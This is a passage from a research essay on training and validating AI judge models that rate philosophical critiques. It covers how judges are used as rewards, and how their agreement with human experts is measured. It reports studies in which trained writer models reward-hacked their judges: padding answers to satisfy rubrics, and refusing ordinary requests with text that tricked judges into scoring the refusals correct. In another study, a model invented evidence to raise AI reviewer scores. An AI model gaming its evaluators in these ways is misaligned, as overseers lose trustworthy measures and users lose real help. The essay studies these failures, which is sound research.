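A bell-shaped target still assumes that reasonable scores cluster around one value. For example, four raters gave Argument P 0.8 and two gave it 0.1, so a narrow bell curve around the mean of 0.57 would put most of the probability on scores that nobody gave. A project with several ratings per critique could use the distribution of those ratings instead. The width of the curve could also vary with the score, since Cooper's team found middling strength scores harder to determine precisely than extreme ones. The experiment didn't compare the spread-out target with a single-digit one, so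 we don't know how much spreading the target helped.

### Half the gap to a stronger judge

The trained judge beat the untrained one on all five test sets. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Three epochs of training were too few. In a follow-up on one split of the data, the experimenters trained for twelve epochs on 262 critiques instead of 343, because they had set some aside for validation. Error on the test set fell from 0.1106 in the untrained model to 0.0758 after three epochs and 0.0532 after twelve. Meanwhile, a measure of how closely the model reproduced its training ratings rose from 0.20 to 0.98. The model had nearly memorised those ratings, including any errors in them, yet it became much better at judging new critiques. Such a large improvement from so few examples suggests that training mostly drew out an ability Qwen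 already had.

The twelve-epoch result comes from a single split of the data and needs repeating. There is probably still room for improvement. When Cooper and colleagues compared ratings of 52 critiques with the average reached after discussion, the raters' first scores had ranking errors of 0.007 to 0.024, while GPT-5's error was 0.068. The sample was small, the margins of error were wide, and each rater's own final scores probably counted towards the average.

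Most of the trained judge's gains were on weak critiques. Before training, Qwen gave an average score of 0.72 to the model-written critiques that the expert rated 0.1 or lower, and 0.62 to the human-written ones. It gave 0.9 or higher to 29% of the first group and 10% of the second. On the same test set, the trained judge gave no critique in either group 0.9 or higher.

This looks like a large improvement in judgement, but some of it could come from the judge marking critiques down for sounding model-written, a shortcut that Cooper's team warned about.

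### What the paraphrase and Mandarin tests rule out

To check for this, the experimenters tested the judge on rewritten critiques and on Mandarin translations. It kept its advantage over the untrained model on the rewrites. The Mandarin results were mixed, and it did worse than the untrained model on two of the five divisions. Longer training seems to help, since in the twelve-epoch run the error in Mandarin fell from 0.0980 to 0.0547, almost the same as in English.

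These tests make it unlikely that the judge improved mainly by memorising phrases, but they don't show that it follows arguments. The untrained model's ratings also barely changed under paraphrase, yet it badly overrated weak critiques, so most of what misled it must survive rewording. A trained judge could rely on other cues that survive rewording, such as a critique's length, number of objections or amount of detail.

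The two tests also can't show whether the judge has learned Cooper's personal standards, because the reference ratings stay the same when the wording changes. If the judge had learned to discount thought experiments like the one about two people without legs, as Cooper may do, it would agree with her on the original English, the paraphrase and the Mandarin translation.

The fall in error from 0.1106 to 0.0532 therefore combines better evaluation of arguments with better prediction of one person's ratings. Better evaluation probably accounts for most of it, because the gains were largest on very weak critiques, which other careful raters would probably reject too. We can be much less sure about critiques in the middle of the scale.

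### When the judge becomes a reward

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* proposes using such judges to train other models to reason better. Developers usually train models this way with reinforcement learning. A model, here called the writer, produces several answers to a prompt, the judge scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The paper predicts that reward hacking will be a major challenge, meaning that writers would learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of learning to reason better.

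If a judge's errors are spread evenly, they make optimizing for its scores less effective but do no other harm. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated a judge whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4,096 outputs improved true quality half as much as choosing with a perfect judge.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose a judge scores every output correctly, except that one in a thousand of the writer's outputs is worthless but contains a trick that earns it the top score. On a test set of 1,000 outputs, the judge's scores would still have a correlation of about 0.99 with true quality. But among 4,096 outputs, there is a 98% chance that at least one contains the trick, and that output would rank first or tie for first. Reinforcement learning would then make the trick more common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence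 Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a reward that looks predictive on the training data but lowers the share of acceptable outputs when optimised.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why errors at the top of the scale matter most. In the standard theory, the fully trained writer produces each answer with a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward / β)

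where β controls how far the writer may move from its original behaviour. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the probability of an answer scored 1.0 by 148 relative to one scored 0.5. When a judge mistakenly gives 0.5 to a worthless answer, the answer therefore stays rare compared with those scored 1.0. When the judge mistakenly gives it 1.0, training promotes it as strongly as the best answers. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a judge that ranks only the top tenth of answers correctly can still guide training well, whereas one that gets the top wrong eventually ruins it.

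They also found that rubrics were least accurate when comparing strong answers. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and separately said which of two answers it preferred. The rubric scores matched its preference 66.2% of the time when both answers came from a weak model, but only 40.3% of the time when both came from a stronger one. Ties counted as mismatches, so the rubrics weren't necessarily worse than guessing and may often have given two good answers the same score. After GPT-4.1 revised the rubrics by comparing four pairs of very good answers, the match rate for the stronger model's answers rose to 49.2%. On medical questions, a model trained with the revised rubrics beat a fixed opponent 31.4% of the time, up from 21.7%. GPT-4.1 also judged these contests, so the gain shows closer agreement with GPT-4.1 but not necessarily better medical answers.

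Human ratings are also least informative about strong outputs, which matter most in training. Conference reviewers and forecasting raters were better at separating poor work from average work than at separating good work from the best, and the trained Qwen judge improved mainly on very weak critiques.

### What happens as training continues

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, grade answers to a separate set of medical questions. The scores from both judges rose at first. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell by more than 21 points from its peak.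 A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain why one score fell while the other rose.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) shows how misleading a judge's initial agreement with stronger models can be. On answers written before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three stronger AI models on 82.9% of medical rubric criteria. During training, GPT-4o-mini credited the model being trained with meeting criteria it had not met before. Early on, all three stronger models rejected 39% of these new credits, weighted by importance, and by the end they rejected 65%. When the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which had initially agreed with the majority on 92.1% of criteria, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Average agreement was therefore a useful guide to which judge was better, but it greatly understated how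 often the weaker judge would be wrong about the answers that training produced.

Even with the better judge, the writer learned to satisfy the rubric at the expense of quality. Three leading AI models chose the trained writer's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they followed the rubric, but chose the untrained writer's on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained writer's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. Training on a rubric can therefore make a model write at length even if none of the people who designed the rubric prefer long answers. The AI models that made these judgements may have shared biases.

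Writers can exploit a judge even when it agrees very closely with the ratings it was trained to imitate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A judge that scored answers without reasoning reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 with the larger judge, twice the 0.44 that experts reached on the overall quality of the Dagstuhl arguments. Yet every writer trained with a judge of this type, whatever the judge's size, ended up earning near-perfect scores from that judge while its scores from the larger judge fell.

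Judges that reasoned before scoring only appeared to solve this problem. The larger judge's scores kept rising, but when the researchers read 100 answers from one of the models trained this way, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that led judges to rate the refusal as correct. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and preferred this model to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing test. A second AI judge may therefore miss problems that a person reading the answers would notice immediately.

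### Limited remedies and a counterexample

Some remedies reduce the damage. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that the same shortcut wouldn't always work. Late in training, the stronger judge scored the 8-billion-parameter writer up to 2 points higher on medical questions and up to 7 points higher on science questions than it did without this change. But the writer's science score still fell at least 16 points from its peak.

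*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a larger gain from making the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the writer's. This cut the rate of wrongly accepted answers from 0.719 to 0.012. The method works for questions with a definite answer. A judge of arguments could write its own assessment of a position before reading a critique, but that assessment might contain the same mistake.

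But imperfect judges don't always ruin training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks with various AI judges, then had three leading models grade the results. On average, training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge gave scores within about one percentage point of those from the best judge, at roughly 1% of the leading models' grading cost. They picked out Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer might not have known to choose it.

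Agreement with the leading models didn't reliably identify the best judge. The largest Qwen3 model scored 0.46 on the medical test after training with Grok 4.20 as the judge but 0.37 with GPT-OSS-20B, even though GPT-OSS-20B agreed more closely with the leading models. Training with some very weak judges made the writer worse than it was before.

One possible explanation is that a judge's random errors cancel out over many training steps, as a rater's do over many critiques, while the writer can learn to exploit consistent errors. Plesner and colleagues didn't test which errors mattered. Their final graders followed the same kind of rubric as the training judges, so they couldn't have detected the loss of quality that Mahmoud's judges noticed only when grading without a rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a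 testbed for studying the question more directly, by planting known biases in a judge and tracking how they lead to reward hacking.

### More critiques or more ratings of each?

A project with a fixed budget for training a judge usually does better to have many critiques rated once than fewer critiques rated several times. Suppose again that some critiques share a weakness and the rater's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, but the critiques' deserved scores now vary around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows how far a model's estimate of the average deserved score would typically be from 0.4 after 60 ratings.

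| Use of the 60 ratings | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 60 critiques, one rating each | 0.029 |
| 20 critiques, three ratings each | 0.034 |
| 2 critiques, thirty ratings each | 0.075 |

All three plans reduce the random errors equally, but the second and third give the model fewer examples to learn from.

The choice of raters can matter more. Suppose each rater also has a personal taste that raises or lowers scores for this kind of critique by about 0.1. If one rater scores all 60 critiques, the typical error rises from 0.029 to 0.10. If six raters with unrelated tastes score ten critiques each, the error rises only to 0.05. By this calculation, giving most critiques a single rating, as LMCA does, is sensible for training, but relying on the same person for nearly all of those ratings is not. Cooper's consistency and experience with the rubric may partly make up for this.

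Experiments in other fields tend to support the same conclusion, though their tasks are not much like judging an argument. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used people's emotion labels to compare spreading a fixed budget across many items with concentrating it on a few. Spreading was better in all 15 comparisons, significantly so in 14. Extra labels for the same item did help a model predict the other raters' verdicts, but the second extra label helped only about a third as much as the first. In object detection, where people draw boxes around things in images, *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) found that repeated labels did not always help but could be worthwhile on a tight budget.

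*Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) proposes dividing an annotation budget unevenly, so that some examples receive one label and others several. For a judge that will serve as a reward, it would make sense to have varied raters score most critiques once and to collect repeated ratings for the critiques the judge scores highest, because mistakes there do the most damage. The highest-scoring outputs will change as the writer learns, so ratings collected before training will gradually stop covering them. Zhang and colleagues describe collecting new human feedback during training as the standard remedy, but a slow and expensive one.

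## How can a judge model be validated when experts disagree?

Developers usually test a judge trained on expert ratings against more ratings from the same experts. The agreement ceiling is the highest score they could reasonably expect. LMCA's estimated ceiling is 85, so a judge that scores 70 has an estimated correlation of 0.70 / 0.85, or 0.82, with whatever the raters have in common. The gap between 70 and 85 may come from poor judgement, scores that vary between runs, or a mistake that the raters share and the judge avoids.

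### Scores at and above the ceiling

An imperfect judge can correlate with the main rater as highly as a perfect judge does. Suppose 72% of the variance in the main rater's scores comes from qualities that all raters respond to, 18% from that rater's own stable standards, and 10% from passing noise. A perfect judge tracks only the shared qualities, so it correlates with the main rater at √0.72, or 0.85. Another judge correlates at only 0.8 with the shared qualities, but also at 0.4 with the main rater's personal standards. Its correlation with the main rater is 0.8 × √0.72 + 0.4 × √0.18, which is also 0.85. Only a different rater's scores would separate the two judges. Against an equally reliable second rater, the perfect judge would still reach 0.85, but the other judge would fall to 0.68.

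A judge that completely learned both the shared qualities and the personal standards could reach 0.95, well above the ceiling. The estimated ceiling may also be too low because of a small sample or a restricted range. Or the judge may have learned a bias that the reference raters share but the people used to estimate the ceiling don't.

None of these explanations requires the judge to reason better than the experts, and an agreement score could never show that it does. When the judge detects a flaw that the raters missed, its rating moves away from theirs, which lowers the score.

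### Leaving one rater out

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a fairer way to compare a judge model with people. Their test leaves out one human rater at a time and compares how closely the judge and that rater each match the remaining raters. In this invented example, the test leaves out Cara.

| Critique | Ann | Ben | Cara | Judge | Closer to Ann and Ben |
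|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Judge |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Cara |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Judge |
| D | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Tie |

Ties count for both sides, so the judge does at least as well as Cara on 75% of the critiques, and Cara does at least as well as the judge on 50%. The test then leaves out Ann and Ben in turn. A judge passes if it has a statistically significant advantage over at least half of the raters. Establishing this usually takes 50 to 100 items.

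The test subtracts a margin from the human percentage before comparing it with the judge's, because human ratings cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 10 percentage points for crowdworkers and 20 for experts. With enough items, a judge that did at least as well as an expert on 55% of critiques could pass even if the expert did at least as well as the judge on 70%. Passing against experts therefore means that the judge is good enough to justify its lower cost, though it may still be a worse rater than they are.

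The test also favors judges that compromise between raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test gives the average of the raters' scores, or the majority's label. Four raters gave Argument P 0.8 and two gave it 0.1. Whichever rater the test leaves out, a judge that gave P 0.57 would be closer to the other five than that rater is, although no rater gave P a middling score.

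*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for projects in which different people rate different items. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the data show that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if alpha among people is 0.40, the swap can lower it to about 0.34 before the judge fails.

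The study tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings, or in 95 when each judge used the prompting method that suited it best. The second figure overstates what developers could expect, since they wouldn't know the best method in advance. Every judge passed with restaurant reviews, but none passed with persuasion, where adding a judge cut alpha from 0.31 to between 0.01 and 0.18. A judge's success on easier texts is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on harder ones. The persuasion result doesn't show that the same models would fail at rating reasoning, since a persuasive argument isn't always a good one.

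One dataset of photographs with known labels provides some evidence that the test picks out accurate judges. The test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. But people were right about these photographs 94% of the time, so agreeing with them was nearly the same as being right.

Passing the test means little when human agreement is very low. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once alpha among people fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The Dagstuhl experts' ratings of style, with an alpha of 0.17, fall below that threshold.

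### Following the majority

A judge can also pass by siding with the majority. Omar and colleagues simulated a panel with a large group and a small group, each with its own correct answers. Judges that followed the large group often passed, but those that followed the small group rarely did when the large group dominated.

Something similar may happen with real panels. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement rose when the judge replaced a person, which suggests that the judge was closer to the typical rater than the person was. That is an improvement if the person had made a mistake, but if the person held a minority view, the judge makes the panel look more united than it is. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group, or failing any judge that raises agreement too much. Testing by group requires knowing which raters belong to which school.

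Neither version of the test would work on most of LMCA, because both need several ratings per item. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant for a single expert, which compares how closely the judge model and other people match that expert's scores. The comparison of GPT-5 with Emery Cooper's colleagues worked in much the same way.

### Separating the grader from the item

These tests say whether a judge could stand in for a rater, but not where the two differ. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use a regression for this. In simplified form, it divides each score into parts:

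score = overall average + effect of the grader + effect of the item + effect of this grader on this kind of item + noise

Suppose an expert gives human-written critiques an average score of 0.6 and model-written ones 0.3, while a judge model gives both kinds an average of 0.5. The judge's average is 0.1 lower than the expert's for human-written critiques and 0.2 higher for model-written ones. With equal numbers of each, these differences partly cancel, and the judge's overall average is only 0.05 higher. But a developer who used the judge to compare people's critiques with a model's would conclude that they were equally good.

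The regression can also test for a preference for long texts or for a judge's own outputs, and it reports the uncertainty of each estimate. Dubois and colleagues illustrate it with simulated data, so their examples aren't evidence about actual judges. If each grader scores each critique only once, the regression can't distinguish a grader's stable opinion of a critique from a one-time error.

It also cannot show whether the judge or the expert is right. In this example, the judge may overrate fluent but empty critiques, or the expert may have recognised the model's style and judged its critiques more harshly.

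### When several answers are defensible

The comparisons so far assume that a rater has one answer for each item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rater may consider several answers reasonable, especially when the text is ambiguous or the rubric is vague. The paper calls this rating indeterminacy. If the instructions require one answer, people and judge models may choose differently even when they interpret the text the same way.

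When raters must choose a single label, measuring agreement with their choices can favor the less accurate judge. Suppose raters label 100 critiques "sound" or "unsound". For 60 of them, only one label is defensible. For the other 40, the raters would accept either label but write "unsound" because they have to pick one. Judge A identifies the same defensible labels as the raters for all 100 critiques, but it outputs "sound" when either label would do, so it agrees with them on 60%. Judge B mislabels 10 of the 60 clear critiques and treats "unsound" as the only defensible label for the other 40, so it agrees with them on 90%. B scores higher even though it identifies the defensible labels correctly for only 50 critiques, while A does so for all 100.

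The remedy is to have raters and judge models tick every label they consider reasonable. Researchers then compare the share of people who ticked each label with the share of runs in which the judge model ticked it. Users can decide how to handle cases where more than one label is reasonable. A content moderator, for example, might remove any comment that could reasonably count as toxic.

Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency, with nine commercial models as judges. They used various measures of agreement to pick the best judge for each task, then checked how well the chosen judge reproduced people's decisions, such as which outputs to filter. They report that judges chosen using standard measures based on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using the multiple-choice method. On toxicity, Mistral Small ranked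 second to last by the standard measure, although it was actually the best judge.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the datasets contained only the human raters' forced choices, not every label they found reasonable. The researchers therefore had to assume how often someone who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. When they assumed this was rare, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as their own measure. It fell clearly behind once the assumed share passed 20–30%.

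The evidence that judges resolve open cases differently is stronger, because the researchers asked the models the questions in both formats. When judges called a summary's writing poor, they would also have accepted the opposite label in 10% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

Projects can avoid much of the problem by adding a "maybe" label and saying exactly when to use it. Projects that have already collected forced-choice labels can collect answers both with and without the "maybe" option for a small sample, then use those answers to adjust the rest. In the experiment, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as a full set.

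The method covers only fixed labels, so it doesn't apply directly to LMCA's scores from 0 to 1. A project like LMCA could ask raters for the range of scores they would accept. This would also show what a rater means by a correctness score of 0.5. A rater who is sure that half the claims are false might accept 0.45 to 0.55, while one who has no idea might accept 0.1 to 0.9.

### Judges that disagree with themselves

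*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gave three open-weight models the same texts and prompt three times. When the models judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources, their agreement with themselves ranged from an alpha of 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose between two chatbot conversations, alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of these comparisons.

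The models are no longer current, but the effect on validation is general. If we treat an alpha of 0.56 as the judge's reliability, a judge that would otherwise reach a ceiling of 0.85 would score only 0.64 on a single run. Averaging ten runs would raise the score to 0.82. A low score from one run may therefore result more from testing the judge only once than from its typical opinion.

Taking the majority verdict of three runs improved accuracy on the summaries by one to three percentage points. Turning off the randomness in the models' outputs makes a judge give the same verdict every time, but accuracy was then slightly lower than in an average single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier also note that these benchmarks have no data on how often people contradict themselves, so we can't say whether the judges were less consistent than human raters.

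### AI reviews of scientific papers

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) compared six models with human reviewers on 984 papers submitted to a reviewing system for computational linguistics. Two human reviewers' overall scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.264. The best combination of model and prompt, which used Qwen3.6-35B, correlated with human reviews at 0.385.

The 0.385 correlation is inflated because it compares the model with whichever human review was closest to its own score, so it doesn't show that the model agreed with people better than they agreed with each other. If every paper had two unrelated human reviews and all scores followed the same bell curve, a model that scored papers at random would correlate at about 0.46 with the closer review. The real inflation was probably smaller, partly because many papers had only one review and the models' scores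 were often too high or too low on average.

Rejected papers give a cleaner comparison because nearly all of them had only one human review to choose from. On these papers, the best model, GPT-5.4, reached a correlation of 0.274. Human reviewers correlated with each other at 0.408, but only 26 rejected papers had more than one review, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.7.

A program that gave every paper 2.5 out of 5 would have missed the average human score by 0.68 points. Every model's error, averaged over the prompts, was larger. With its best prompt, GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better than the program, at 0.65.

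Hatzel and colleagues also tested whether authors could raise their scores by revising papers to please an AI reviewer. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper, edited it in response, and repeated the process ten times. Some versions allowed only edits that left the content intact, such as simplifying or clarifying the text. Another let the model invent evidence and better results. The process could be effective in some settings, and overall scores rose for 36% of the papers.

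Some of these papers may have become clearer, and some increases may only reflect the reviewer's inconsistency. The experiment also made the reviewer easy to game, because the same model, with the same prompt, both advised the author and reviewed the paper. But a real author could often guess which popular model a reviewer would use. A judge that agrees with experts on papers written for people may agree with them much less once authors write for the judge. Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem, because the model being trained to write moves away from the kind of text on which developers tested its judge.

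### Checks that need no agreed answer

Developers can learn something about a judge without knowing what score any critique deserves, for example by planting a flaw in one. The good critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument says that the second premise brings in the "ought". If a developer changes "second" to "first" and adjusts the explanation to match, the critique becomes wrong, and the judge's score for it should fall sharply. Raters need only agree that the change made the critique worse. The developer should also make harmless edits of about the same size, since a judge that marks down any altered text would otherwise appear good at finding flaws.

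The opposite check changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so the score should stay the same. The paraphrase and Mandarin tests of the trained Qwen judge are examples. Developers can also add padding or change the author's name. Someone has to confirm that the meaning is the same, because even a small change to a philosophical claim can matter.

A third kind of check looks for contradictions between a model's answers. *BaRDa* (2023), a dataset for separating factual knowledge from reasoning ability, measures how often a model accepts the premises of an inference but rejects its conclusion:

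consistency = 1 − (inferences with accepted premises and a rejected conclusion / all inferences with accepted premises)

If a model accepts the premises of 40 inferences but rejects the conclusions of six of them, its consistency is 85%. Measuring this doesn't require knowing whether the premises are true, but someone must check that the conclusions follow from them.

The ACCoRD benchmark, which makes up the consistency part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies the same idea to beliefs and preferences about conceptual questions. For example, a model that gives utilitarianism a 30% chance of being true shouldn't give "utilitarianism is true and animals matter morally" a 40% chance. The index includes only the 567 constraints that Anthropic's team checked and approved. Checking matters because a faulty constraint would penalise a model for being right.

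Researchers can also test whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its more detailed ones. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) does this for ratings of a medical study's risk of bias. Under the official rules, a study's overall rating depends on its worst rating in any area, so the test compares the model's overall verdict with the one its own answers imply. LMCA's rubric allows a looser version of this test, since a judge that rates a critique central and strong should rarely give it a very low overall score.

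But a judge can be consistent and wrong. Claude Opus 4's scores for the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument were consistent with one another, although it had badly overrated the critique.

Finally, developers can test a judge in a field where outcomes are known. They could train it on philosophical critiques, have it score the rationales for forecasts of events after its training data ends, and check whether the higher-scoring rationales came with more accurate forecasts. Success would suggest that the judge had learned something more general than its raters' taste in philosophy. But forecasting depends heavily on facts and base rates, which help little in deciding whether groups have moral claims. Decision theory questions with provable answers are closer to philosophy, although solving a problem is a different skill from rating someone else's argument about it.

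| Check | What a good result supports | A poor judge that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws, with harmless edits for comparison | The judge notices the kinds of mistake that developers planted | One that weighs real objections badly |
| Rewrites with the same meaning | The score doesn't depend on wording | One that gives everything 0.5 |
| Logical consistency | The judge's answers don't contradict one another | One with a coherent but mistaken standard |
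| Outcomes in another field | The judge recognises some reasoning that leads to correct answers | One whose skill doesn't carry over to philosophy |

The checks are more useful together. For example, a judge that scores everything 0.5 passes the rewriting test but fails when a developer plants a flaw. Even a judge that passes all four checks could still share a whole profession's blind spot, since people write the flaws and approve the constraints.

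### When the judge may be right

When the judge's score differs widely from the reference rating, the developer can ask new experts to decide between them without knowing which score came from the judge. The original raters shouldn't do this, since the area chairs at NeurIPS and their supervisors rarely decided that the other committee had been right.

Which items the adjudicators review also matters. Suppose judges A and B each disagree with the reference ratings on 30 of 100 critiques. If the adjudicators review only A's disputes and overturn the reference on ten, A's agreement rises from 70% to 80%, while B has had no comparable chance to be proved right. The adjudicators should therefore review both judges' disputes. They should also review a random sample of critiques on which everyone agreed, because the judges and the raters may have made the same mistake.

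Adjudicators who see only the critique and the two scores may repeat the original oversight. Someone who reads the Aunt Dahlia argument quickly will probably accept the bad critique, as Opus 4 did. A short explanation that the first premise only reports a belief would let them check this in seconds. But an AI judge can also write a fluent defence of a mistaken score, and adjudicators may have no quick way to find the error when the question is contested.

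By working in stages, a project can benefit from the reasons and still measure their influence. Adjudicators first score the critique themselves. Next, they see the two competing scores and choose between them. Finally, they read reasons for both sides, edited into the same style so that the writing doesn't reveal the source. The project keeps the verdicts from every stage. If an adjudicator changes sides, they should name the specific claim or step they had missed.

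Control questions with provable answers can show how often a judge's reasons mislead adjudicators. Suppose adjudicators back the judge on 12 of 40 disputed critiques before reading its reasons and on 24 afterwards. On the control questions, reading the reasons raises the rate at which they back the judge from 50% to 90% when it is right and from 10% to 30% when it is wrong. If they behave the same way on the critiques, both results imply that the judge was right about 20 of the 40. The adjudicators would then have failed to back about half of its correct verdicts before reading the reasons, and would have accepted about six of its 20 mistakes afterwards.

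The estimate could still overstate the judge's reliability. A false step is easier to identify in a decision theory proof than in an argument about freedom, so misleading reasons may be persuasive more often on the disputed critiques than on the controls.

If new adjudicators repeatedly agree with the judge over the raters and can point to what the raters overlooked, that is good evidence that the judge detects some mistakes its raters miss. It is much better evidence than a score above the ceiling, though it covers only mistakes that people can recognise once shown them. On other critiques, the adjudicators may understand both sides' reasons and still disagree, as LMCA's raters did over whether someone born without legs is free to walk. The project can then record both scores as defensible and stop penalising a judge for either one.
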